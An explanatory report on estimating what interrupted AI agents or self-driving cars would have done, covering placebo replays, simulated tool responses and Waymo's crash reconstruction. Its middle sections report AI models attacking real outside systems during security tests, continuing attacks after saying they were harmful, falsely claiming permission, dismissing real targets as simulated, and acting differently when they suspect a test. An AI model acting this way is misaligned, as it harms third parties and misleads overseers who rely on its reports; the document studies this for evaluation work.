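A replay may differ from the original run even if the model's output doesn't depend on the batch. The model generated the original text one token at a time, whereas a replay loads that text all at once as part of the prompt. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic only if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always give exactly the same next-token scores, however the server did the work. They tested two set-ups of each program's special mode. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, three of the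 four set-ups passed every test, but the fourth gave matching scores for generated and loaded text in only 3 of 384 comparisons. With another, Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test. Their own system, also called Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

Customers of a hosted model have less control. OpenAI says that outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and a code identifying the server configuration all match. Microsoft warns that some variation is common even then. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed, none of 4 comparable calls to a model hosted by another company reproduced the original response, while all 34 calls to a server they controlled did. Four calls are few, but an investigator using a hosted model should treat each continuation as a fresh sample. Fresh samples are enough to estimate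 how often a behavior occurs, but they don't allow the investigator to rerun the AI with the same random noise, which could settle what it would have done in a single run.

### Placebo replay

Because outcomes vary by chance, a run that goes better after an intervention might have gone better anyway. Luan and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 200 web tasks to three systems of cooperating agents and collected 536 failures. They reran each failed task from the start at temperature zero, up to three times, with no advice or correction. These reruns succeeded in 6.90% of cases.

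Asking the agents to reflect on their mistakes repaired 4.29% of the failures, and having a second agent criticise the result repaired 3.73%, both with the same three attempts. Neither did better than trying again, but without the figure for retrying, both would have looked useful. Chance also caused successful tasks to fail. When the researchers reran 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once.

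Restarting from a point inside the run reproduces the original more closely than starting over. Replays that preserved the steps before the error reproduced the same failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for full reruns. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when the replay preserved two or three steps and 26 points when it preserved nine or more, which is encouraging for interventions late in a long run. Some of the remaining mismatches occurred because an external service responded differently. In one case, Wikipedia returned a result for the original request but a rate-limit error for the replayed one. Others were probably scoring errors, since a language model judged whether two failures were the same. When the researchers audited 72 of its judgments, they found 5 errors, all of them genuine matches that the model had marked as mismatches.

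A *placebo replay* restarts the AI with its original action unchanged, to measure what restarting alone changes. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses placebo replays to study AI agents playing a game in which some players hide their roles. The researchers rewrote one player's speech and replayed the rest of that day in the game. Their model could respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero, so they also replayed each day twice with nothing rewritten and compared the altered replays with these unaltered ones.

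The company's replays of interrupted runs already keep the agent's own action, so they have the same form as placebo replays. The company still needs to know whether restarting changes the harm rate. It could take test runs recorded with no overseer, restart them partway through and compare the new harm rate with the recorded one. The 900 uninterrupted runs are less suitable. The overseer left them alone partly because nothing alarming happened later, and a fresh continuation may go wrong where the original didn't.

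### ReplayRCA

Canale and Soulis built the placebo into the score of their benchmark, ReplayRCA. Its simulated back office is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. To restore the state before a given step, the software repeats every earlier action and checks that each result matches the log byte for byte. It then replaces the agent's next action with one chosen by another AI model, and the same agent continues on its own, five times in all. The software also draws five continuations with the agent's original action. If *S* is 1 for a continuation that completes the task and 0 for one that doesn't, the score for replacing action *a*ₜ with *a*′ at step *t* is

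repair = (1/*k*) Σ *S*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σ *S*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ), with *k* = 5.

The second term, the placebo, is the quantity that matters for *h* because it estimates how the run would have gone without the intervention.

In one run, an agent handling a complaint about late deliveries failed to send the customer a complete email. Seven of the 13 models that diagnosed the failure wrote a replacement email, and all 5 continuations from each one succeeded. Only 1 of 5 continuations succeeded with the agent's own email, so each of these models scored 80 points. An eighth model instead changed a refund one step earlier, and none of its 5 continuations succeeded. With the agent's own refund, 3 of 5 succeeded, so the change scored −60 points. It might have looked harmless if compared only with the original run, which also failed.

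Canale and Soulis also found placebo success high enough to distort results. They restarted 62 failed runs at random steps with the original action in place, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, the diagnosing model would have received credit for all of those successes. This rate is much higher than the 6.90% in SymTrace, partly because the agents, tasks and restart points differ, so an investigator can't use a placebo rate from another study.

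The second part of the benchmark is the test of live supervisors described earlier. It used 87 runs, 62 heading for failure and 25 for success. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far, without knowing how it would end, and could use its one replacement. The best of the five supervisors raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 points over the placebo, and the worst raised it by 30.6. Both intervened in nearly all of those runs, so many runs failed despite an intervention. A logged intervention is therefore weak evidence that the run ended well.

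Canale and Soulis chose their runs in a way that suits a benchmark better than an estimate of harm. They began with 143 candidates, 78 failures and 65 successes, and restarted each one five times with its original action at the first irreversible step. They kept a failure only if at most one continuation succeeded, and a success only if at least four did, which left 103 runs. This gives a clear baseline for measuring an intervention's effect, but the 40 discarded runs are those whose outcome depended most on chance. An estimate of what would have happened has to include these hard cases.

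Dropping runs whose continuations disagree would bias the company's estimate of *h*. Suppose, as before, that 60 of its interrupted runs had a 10% chance of ending in harm and the other 40 had a 60% chance, so *h* is 30. If the company kept only runs in which at least four of five continuations agreed, about 72 would remain, and most of the dropped runs would be from the riskier 40. Scaling up from the remaining runs would give an estimate of about 22.

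The problem may grow as agents improve. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect stable failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 attempts, it produced only three failures that recurred when it tried the task again from the start. When those three runs were replayed from the first irreversible step, they succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so none passed the calibration.

### How many continuations to draw

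If a continuation from a given prefix has probability *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* independent continuations are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When all *n* are harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is the value that makes this expression equal to 0.05.

| Continuations, none harmful | Highest compatible harm rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Five harmless continuations are therefore weak evidence that an interrupted run was safe. If none of *n* continuations is harmful and *n* is about 20 or more, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of harm is roughly 3 divided by *n*. Mixed results also leave wide intervals. If the agent deleted the folder in 12 of 20 continuations, the 95% interval for its chance of doing so runs from 36% to 81%.

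To estimate *h*, the company needs good coverage of the interrupted runs more than precision about any one of them. Fifty continuations of a single run all start from the same task, the same files and the same earlier mistakes. They reveal a lot about that run and nothing about the others. Suppose the company can afford 500 continuations, and the 100 runs have the mix of risks described above:

| Design | Typical 95% range for *h* | Harm rate across all 1,000 runs |
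|---|---|---|
| 50 continuations from each of 10 randomly chosen runs | 15 to 45 | 3.3% to 6.3% |
| 5 continuations from each of the 100 runs | 27 to 33 | 4.5% to 5.1% |

For the first design, the real margin of error is nearly four times as large as the one calculated by treating the 500 continuations as independent runs. That calculation gives a margin of about 4 either way for both designs.

Canale and Soulis saw the same pattern in their data. Using only one of the five continuations for each intervention changed a diagnosing model's score by just 3.2 points on average. But they would have needed about 84 failed runs instead of 62 to reliably detect a 10-point difference between two of the top models.

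These ranges cover only chance variation between continuations. In a test with software-engineering agents, *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) added random errors to replayed steps. Averaging two samples instead of using one recovered some of the lost performance, but the paper notes that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift. A newer model version or a language model standing in for the original tools could cause such a shift. If the replayed agent were 10 percentage points less likely to cause harm than the original, the company would estimate *h* at about 20 instead of 30, however many continuations it drew.

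## Simulating tool responses when an agent's run is continued

To learn what a stopped agent would have done, an investigator has to let it continue, which could mean letting it send emails, make payments and change databases. The investigator could run the denied deletion on a copy of the folder, but a blocked email to a customer is harder to test. Sending it now could do the harm that the overseer prevented, and the customer would be reacting to an email that arrived weeks late. The past state of outside systems is often gone too. For example, colleagues may have edited the shared files since, and a service that was down that afternoon may be working again.

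AI developers have the same problem when they want to know how a new model will behave before they release it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI has a new model take over tasks that an older one began. For coding agents, rebuilding the exact state of every outside system can be infeasible, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the leaks and damage that the researchers wanted to predict.

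They used a *tool simulator*, a second language model that reads each of the agent's tool requests and writes the response the tool would have given. If the agent emails a customer, the simulator returns a confirmation, but no email is sent. If the agent then checks for a reply, the simulator has to generate the result, including whether the customer answered and what the answer was.

### Four aids for the simulator

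A simulator given only the conversation has to invent a great deal, so the OpenAI researchers gave it four more sources of information. Each has a limit that matters for interrupted runs.

| Aid | How the simulator uses it | Limit for an interrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Repeats the recorded result if the agent makes the same request, and adapts it for a similar one | The log has no result for an action that never ran |
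| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated copy | Runs commands that need no outside system and returns the real output | Someone must have kept the code, including unsaved changes |
| Past tool requests and responses from other conversations | Checks what a tool's responses normally look like | The normal response may be wrong for an unusual case |
| Read-only access to network services | Looks up what a request would probably have returned | The service returns today's data, and can't show what a change would have done |

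The original run also lets the simulator reproduce faults, such as a brief service outage. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. They note that the original run helps less once the new model takes a substantially different path.

When a run was interrupted, the simulated continuation diverges from the log immediately, because the rest of the log follows from the intervention. The simulator can still use the earlier part of the run, but it has no record of how the run would have continued without the intervention. In OpenAI's test, the simulator had a record of the full run because the older model had finished the task. The test results are therefore probably better than an investigator could expect for interrupted runs.

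### The test on coding runs

Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex running GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 redid the final turn (everything the agent did after the user's last message), while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, received the shared history, followed by the real and simulated final turns in random order, and had to pick the real one.

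The judge mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%. Every aid the researchers tested helped by itself, and the gains added up. The researchers had also spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's, so the judge was not easy to fool by the standards of that model.

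Later figures are a little lower. OpenAI reported that, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated turns by the same model passed for real 42% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 42.6% for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. Both the judge and the model doing the work had changed since the first test, so it isn't clear which accounts for the drop.

All of these tests used tasks for which OpenAI could recover the code. When an agent works mostly on payments or customer accounts, the simulator has less code to run and has to make up more of the tool responses.

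### Why passing for real is not enough

Two tool responses can seem equally plausible to a judge and still lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose one in 20 of the folders an agent wants to delete holds the only copy of a customer's records, and the rest hold temporary files. A simulator that always lists temporary files would look realistic every time, but the estimated rate of harm would be zero when the true rate was 5%.

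Rare events hardly affect the judge's score. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol covered 54,218 tasks. An automatic monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Even if the judge had spotted the simulation in all 73, the share of simulated turns that passed for real would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

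One line in a tool's response can change what an agent does next. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models attacked real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The researchers restarted three of the runs from chosen points, often after editing the transcript. When a continuation lasted more than one turn, another Claude model wrote the tool responses. The same method applies to an interrupted run, although no overseer had stopped these runs at the points studied.

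In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 had come across a real company's system. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model acted on the system in about 69% of continuations. The share fell to about 23% when the researchers added a notice to one tool response stating that access was not permitted. More serious actions, such as changing data, fell from about 21% to 2%. A simulated response could look real with or without the notice. If the real system displayed one and the simulator left it out, the estimate of how often the model would act on the system would be about three times too high.

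Comparing behaviour directly is a better check than asking a judge. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own turns with simulated tools, which is close to a placebo replay that uses the simulator. Rates of each kind of misbehaviour were similar to those in the real runs. OpenAI's simulation also predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and the company's monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. This second check was easier than a true forecast because some of the prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

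These results are good evidence that the simulator can estimate rates for ordinary coding work. They are weaker evidence about any single run, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a rate. Results may also differ in other settings. For example, the largest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary chats came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments.

### A run that stopped on its own

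In one of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased internal research model recognised the name of a real company after more than 1,200 actions, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. Someone who saw only the log would naturally conclude that this model stops once it learns that its target is real.

Anthropic restarted the run from that point and let each continuation take up to 10 actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the continuations. The recorded run was apparently lucky, which an investigator could not have known from the log alone.

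Anthropic points out that the model might still have been likely to stop eventually, depending on how its successive decisions are related. If it has an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of 10 actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). If the decisions are fully correlated, a continuation that doesn't stop in the first block never will, and the figure stays at 5.5%.

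In an intermediate case, a tenth of continuations might start out cautiously and have a 55% chance of stopping in each block, while the others never stop. The overall chance of stopping in the first block would also be 5.5%.

| Actions after the restart | Stopped, if blocks are independent | Stopped, if only a cautious tenth ever stop | Stopped, if fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
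| 50 | 25% | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 43% | 10% | 5.5% |
| 500 | 94% | 10% | 5.5% |

Continuations of 10 actions fit all three columns equally well, and Anthropic is unsure whether the decisions are closer to independent or correlated. The independent column may be too optimistic, because the first block began just as the model came across the company's name, and later blocks might not give it as strong a reason to stop.

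Longer continuations would help settle this, but they require more simulated responses. If each response had a 1% chance of containing an error that mattered, 63% of continuations with 100 responses would contain at least one.

Anthropic also changed what the model saw and thought. The model stopped in 5.5% of continuations from the untouched transcript. It stopped in none when a fictitious company replaced the real one, and in all of them when the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. With a neutral opening, it stopped in 14%. Some of the effect may therefore come from the insertion itself, so this kind of edit needs a neutral control too.

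The options available to the agent also affect what it does. This model had no approved way to give up when its original target went offline. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task with a command if the environment had failed. In every continuation from around the time the target went offline, the model used the command within four turns. An investigator who gives a restored agent an exit it didn't have, or removes one it had, will estimate the wrong counterfactual.

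Replacing the original with another model would not have worked either. Anthropic had eight other Claude models continue from where the research model had stopped. Claude Mythos 5.1 backed off in about 14% of continuations, Claude Mythos 5 in under 1%, and the other six never did. A replay with a successor model could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

### Continuing from a prefix that contains misconduct

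Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the incident that worried Anthropic most. The researchers suspected that it had kept going largely because it had already started. They restarted it near points where it had taken harmful actions and inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

When this reminder was the last thing in the transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90% of continuations. That share fell to 55% with one of the model's own turns between the reminder and the restart, 45% with two, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, none stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

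A prefix that contains misconduct makes further misconduct more likely. If an overseer stopped an agent that had already been misbehaving for ten steps, the run should still continue from a prefix that includes those steps when the goal is to estimate what the intervention prevented, because they really happened. Estimating how often the agent would start misbehaving, however, requires restarting from before the first bad step, or from the beginning of the task.

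The positions of earlier corrections also matter. An overseer might have corrected the agent three turns before the final intervention. If the investigator's software shortens the history and puts all the user's instructions at the end, that old correction becomes the latest message. In Anthropic's experiment, a difference in position of that size raised the share of continuations that stopped from 40% to 90%.

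The same result is a reason to be cautious about logs in which an agent behaves well after a denial. A denial with reasons resembles a scope reminder, and the agent takes its next action while the denial is fresh. If the denial's effect also fades, the agent may return to the blocked approach a few turns later. Nobody has shown that ordinary coding agents do this, but a developer could check by reading further into the log.

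### Asking the AI what it would have done

Simulating tool responses takes much more work than asking the agent what it was about to do, but there is evidence against relying on the agent's answer. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 discovered a similar incident in its own testing, affecting 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the most serious run, which was by Claude Mythos 5.

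A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary from just before a key step in the attack and edited it by adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the person being targeted was real and had no connection with the test. With each version, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns, using a simulator with no internet access. They also separately asked it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

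With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 continuations, where continuing could mean carrying out, attempting or preparing for a harmful action. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25.

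Six of the seven models compared often continued after a version of the summary, even though they said, when asked about that version, that continuing would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. The mismatch between the models' answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the targeted person was real.

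Anthropic found something similar when it asked its internal research model whether it would take the next step if it knew for certain the target was real. The model said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. These responses don't strictly contradict themselves, because the question was hypothetical, but they would mislead anyone who took "no" as a prediction that the model would stop.

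How researchers ask a question can also change the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to one question, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. Claude Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the real company's system. When the researchers then asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

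A question may work partly like a scope reminder. It interrupts the task and makes possible harm the latest subject in the conversation, so the agent is no longer in the situation it would have been in if nobody had asked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest another possibility, that training in good behaviour carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They didn't have the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this explanation.

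Anthropic trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That may be reasonable for understanding why a model acted. But the gap in the British experiments is too large to ignore when estimating how often a model would have acted, and it is dangerous because the answers made the models look safer than they were.

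### When the AI notices the simulation

Running the AI with simulated tools has its own weakness, because the AI may recognise that its surroundings are simulated and behave differently as a result. This is called *simulation awareness*. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the edited summaries for this reason. In 89% of runs on a wider set of 100 simulated security challenges, Astra stated in its reasoning that its tool results were made up. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and each of the other six models did so in fewer than 10%.

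Astra seemed much less suspicious in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, where 9.6% of its turns contained signs that it thought it was in a test. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. These figures don't measure quite the same thing as the British ones, and a security challenge arouses more suspicion than everyday coding. OpenAI's simulator could also use real code and services, which probably helped keep suspicion low.

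OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% more informative about realism than these rates, because the original runs came from a mix of models. But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra showed awareness more than three times as often as Sol on the same tasks. A weaker judge may miss flaws that the model inside the simulation can detect.

An agent's suspicion that its situation isn't real could push an estimate of harm up or down. An agent that thinks nothing is real may do things that it would otherwise avoid. In simulated security challenges that Anthropic built after its incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those harmful runs it reasoned as if either the whole environment or the people in it were fake. An agent that suspects its behaviour is being tested may instead behave better than it otherwise would. Järviniemi and colleagues found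 that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but also suspected such a test more often, so the researchers couldn't tell how much the models had really improved.

A model's claim that it is in a simulation doesn't prove that the simulated tool responses were unrealistic. During the real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet simulated. Anthropic showed the tool responses from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The belief seems to have partly served to justify what the model was already doing, and it could arise in a perfectly realistic replay too.

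As a check, OpenAI tried discarding the continuations in which the AI voiced suspicion. Across all tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, so Astra had 53% fewer. Among tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the difference. For estimating a harm rate, though, discarding these cases has the same drawback as dropping interrupted runs from a log, because the tasks that arouse suspicion may also be the riskier ones. It also doesn't address suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

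The company with 1,000 agent runs can work out how far off its estimate of *h* might be if agents notice that the tools are simulated. Suppose that only the 40 riskier interrupted runs need simulated tools, that *h* would be 30 with real tools, and that whether an agent notices is unrelated to what it would otherwise have done. The estimate is furthest off if agents that notice never do harm, or if they always do. If agents notice in 10% of continuations, the estimate would be between 28 and 32. If they notice in 89%, it could be anywhere from 9 to 44. With a model that notices that often, the company would do better not to report an estimate from simulated tools.

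## Reconstructing what a self-driving car would have done

When a safety driver takes over a self-driving car, a developer usually needs to simulate only the next few seconds. Cars can brake and turn only so hard, which limits what could have happened in that time, and the car's sensors have recorded the road and everyone nearby. This makes the problem easier than continuing an office agent's run, where a simulated customer could reply with almost anything. The main difficulty is that other road users respond to the car, and the recording shows only how they responded to the human's driving.

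Schwall and colleagues published the procedure that Waymo used to reconstruct what its cars would have done if the safety driver had not intervened. Their data cover 6.1 million miles driven with a safety driver in the Phoenix area during 2019, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and 65,000 miles driven without one between January 2019 and September 2020.

### Waymo's procedure

The procedure has five steps:

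1. Restart the software version that was running on the car at the time. Give it the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the sensor recordings.
2. Compute the path the car would have taken.
3. Check whether the simulated car would ever have been in the same place at the same time as another road user in the recording.
4. If so, replace the recorded behaviour of that road user with a model of how people try to avoid collisions.
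5. If the two still touch, grade the severity of the contact.

Waymo had newer software by the time it published the results, but its engineers had used the 2019 disengagements to improve it. Running the new version on those disengagements could have made the 2019 cars look safer than they were.

Schwall and colleagues explain the fourth step with a hypothetical case. A self-driving car starts to slow for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the software keeps slowing the car, and the recorded car behind drives through the space the simulated car occupies, although a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

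In Waymo's model, a road user responds when something unexpected happens, such as the car ahead braking. After a reaction time, the simulated person brakes or swerves, within the limits of human ability. Waymo has separate models for truck drivers, cyclists, pedestrians and other road users, and calibrated them with data from real collisions and near-collisions. The models are proprietary, so they are hard for outsiders to check.

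The severity grade depends on what the car touches, how fast and at what angle. It runs from S0, for contacts unlikely to injure anyone, to S3, for those that could cause critical injuries. An S1 contact has at least a 10% chance of causing at least a minor injury. Waymo grades only the first impact, so it would miss the more severe second impact if a light bump pushed a car into the path of a truck. Such cases are rare. In 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles on comparable roads, and 95% of the fatal ones, the first impact was at least as severe as any later one.

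### What the simulations added

Waymo's cars had 20 real contacts, including one in which a pedestrian or cyclist touched a stationary car. Another 27 disengagements involved contact only in simulation. In two of the 20 real cases, the safety driver had taken over before the contact, and simulating the event without the takeover gave a somewhat worse result. Waymo counted those two by their simulated outcome, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

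The 18 actual contacts amount to about 3.0 per million miles, and including the simulated ones raises the rate to 7.7. A company that ignored the simulated contacts would therefore underestimate how often its cars would touch something without a safety driver by a factor of about 2.6. The number of simulated contacts, 29, is Waymo's estimate of the quantity called *h* in the discussion of the 1,000 agent runs.

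If the contacts were independent, a count of 47 would be compatible with a long-run rate of 5.7 to 10.2 per million miles. This range accounts for chance but not for any errors in the simulation.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, with one vehicle crossing or turning | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, with both travelling the same way | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching a stationary Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
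| Another vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The simulated contacts also differed in kind from the actual ones. In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the back of the Waymo car, often while the Waymo car was stationary. A safety driver can do little to prevent that, but can often avoid a vehicle that pulls out or turns across the car's path. Someone who looked only at the actual contacts would therefore conclude that crossing traffic was hardly a problem.

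In four of the angled cases, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right, with its signal on, when another car tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver took over each time. In simulation, the software made the turn and the cars collided. These four cases are particularly useful to a developer because a change to the software could plausibly prevent such collisions.

The simulated contacts were more serious on average. Thirteen of the 29 were S1, compared with four of the 18 actual contacts. Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated.

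No contact reached S2 or S3, but 6.1 million miles is too short a distance to show that severe collisions are very rare. The rule used for harmless continuations gives an upper 95% limit of about 3 severe collisions per 6.1 million miles, or one every 2 million miles.

### One response for many possible drivers

Waymo's model always gives the same response to the same situation, although real drivers vary. A variation on the pedestrian example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the self-driving car and the car behind it are both travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 20 metres apart. These figures are within the ranges that *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) obtained by reconstructing real rear-end crashes in China.

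In the recording, the safety driver takes over and neither car slows down. In the simulation, the software brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes equally hard after a reaction time. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they start braking, so the gap shrinks by the distance the rear car travels during the reaction time.

| Reaction time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
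|---|---|---|
| 1.0 seconds | 15 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 1.25 seconds | 18.75 m | Stops 1.25 m short |
| 1.5 seconds | 22.5 m | Hits at 5.5 m/s (12 mph) |
| 2.0 seconds | 30 m | Hits at 11 m/s (25 mph) |

The driver behind must react within 1.33 seconds to avoid a collision. If a quarter of drivers would take longer than that, the chance of contact is 25%. Over 100 such events, a model with a fixed reaction time of 1 second would predict no contacts and one with a fixed time of 1.5 seconds would predict 100, although the expected number is 25.

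Some of these errors cancel out across a varied set of events, but not if the simulated drivers are consistently too quick or too slow. Schwall and colleagues suggest giving each event a probability of contact instead of a single outcome, which would also show which results are close calls. In one of their simulated contacts, another vehicle swerved in front of the Waymo car and braked hard for no apparent reason, and the Waymo car touched it at a relative speed of 1 mph. Slightly earlier braking would have avoided the contact.

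Sometimes the result depends on a judgement about how one person would have behaved. Late one night, a vehicle came towards a Waymo car on the wrong side of the road. In simulation, the Waymo car braked to a stop in its lane, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Waymo assumed that the other driver would not have reacted, because the circumstances and the vehicle's movement suggested that the driver was badly impaired or tired. That seems reasonable, but if the driver had noticed the stationary car in time to avoid it, the result would have been a near miss instead of a collision that set off airbags.

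### Contacts that the procedure could miss

Waymo models another road user's response only if the first simulation shows an overlap. The model can therefore remove a contact, but it can't add one where the first simulation showed none. Suppose a van starts to pull out of a side street but stops when the safety driver honks. The van is stationary in the recording, so the simulated car may pass in front of it without contact. Without the horn, the van might have kept moving and hit the car.

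Even a low rate of such errors could matter because there are so many disengagements. In more than 99.9% of them, the simulation produced no contact. If that share applies to the same 6.1 million miles, 29 simulated contacts imply at least 29,000 disengagements. If the simulation wrongly showed no contact in one in 1,000 of those, it missed about 29 contacts, and the true rate would be about 12.5 contacts per million miles instead of 7.7.

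The real error rate is probably lower, since most disengagements are unrelated to safety and many probably happen with nobody nearby. A company could reduce the problem by modelling the responses of all nearby road users in the small share of takeovers that look dangerous, whether or not the recorded paths overlap.

### Sensor data from the wrong path

After a takeover, the sensors record the path that the human drove. The recordings match what the software would have received at the moment of takeover, but they become less accurate as the two paths separate. Suppose the human keeps a steady speed where the software would have braked at 2 metres per second squared. The real and simulated cars are 1 metre apart after one second, 4 metres after two and 25 metres after five.

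A difference of a few metres in a car's position can determine when another vehicle comes into view. In two of the five simulated contacts in which an airbag was expected to deploy, the other vehicle had been hidden from the Waymo car before pulling out. In one of those two, the software had no time to slow the car much before impact. From a slightly different position, the car might have detected the vehicle earlier and braked for longer, or detected it later and hit it harder.

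Other road users add to the error over time. A small difference in when one driver brakes changes what the next driver does, and after ten seconds the recording may be of little use. The simulations therefore cover only a few seconds, so they miss any trouble that develops later.

### Reactive traffic

One solution to the problem with the one-way check is to let every road user react from the start. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, did this at simulated intersections to test a planner, the part of the software that decides how a car should move. When the planner's car crashed, they rewound the simulation by a reaction time and ran it again with a modified planner, letting all the other vehicles make their own decisions again. They rewound no further because that could have changed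 the whole course of events.

The researchers trained the other vehicles by trial and error, then chose a set that drove in noticeably different ways. Instead of using Waymo's single response, an investigator could simulate each disengagement with every type of driver in a similar set and report how often contact occurs. That share would be meaningful only if each type were weighted by how common it is on real roads. If a tenth of the simulated drivers were reckless, compared with one in 1,000 real drivers, the estimate would be far too high.

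Newer traffic models learn from recordings of real roads. At each moment, the model uses the road layout and everyone's recent movements to predict how each road user will move next, much as a language model predicts the next token. Because the predictions include some randomness, an investigator can run the same scene many times and count how often road users make contact. Collisions and near misses are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic, so the models have few examples of what people do in an emergency and are weak in the situations that matter here.

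Some recent tests still use traffic that doesn't react. Zhou had Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, control a simulated car following a car that moved along a predetermined path. The fixed path is less of a problem here than in Waymo's example, where the car behind was the one on a fixed path. Drivers respond mainly to what is ahead of them, so the car in front would probably have moved in much the same way whatever Apollo did.

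### Re-rendered sensor data

Zhou's simulator also generated the sensor data that Apollo received, so the data always matched the simulated car's position. But a purely virtual road can lack details that confuse real software, such as glare or a half-hidden sign. *Sensor re-rendering* combines the two approaches. It builds a three-dimensional model of the real scene from the camera images and laser measurements in the log, then computes what the sensors would have recorded from another position. A common technique is Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour.

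Re-rendering can show the driving software the scene from further back if it would have braked earlier than the human did. The method works best close to the path the car actually drove. The car passed each point only once, so its images may not include the far side of a parked truck, and the renderer has to fill in what was there. Moving objects are harder still, because if a simulated cyclist swerves in response to the car, the renderer has to show the cyclist in a pose that no camera recorded.

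Realistic images don't guarantee an accurate result, just as realistic tool responses don't guarantee one for an agent. If a re-rendered pedestrian is slightly blurred, a person watching the video may not notice, but the driving software might recognise the pedestrian a fifth of a second late. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 3 metres in that time.

### Measuring the gap between simulation and road

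A developer can check part of the method with a placebo replay, by restarting the simulation partway through a stretch the software drove without interruption and comparing the simulated path with the real one. The error after one, two and five seconds shows how quickly the simulation becomes unreliable. Schwall and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

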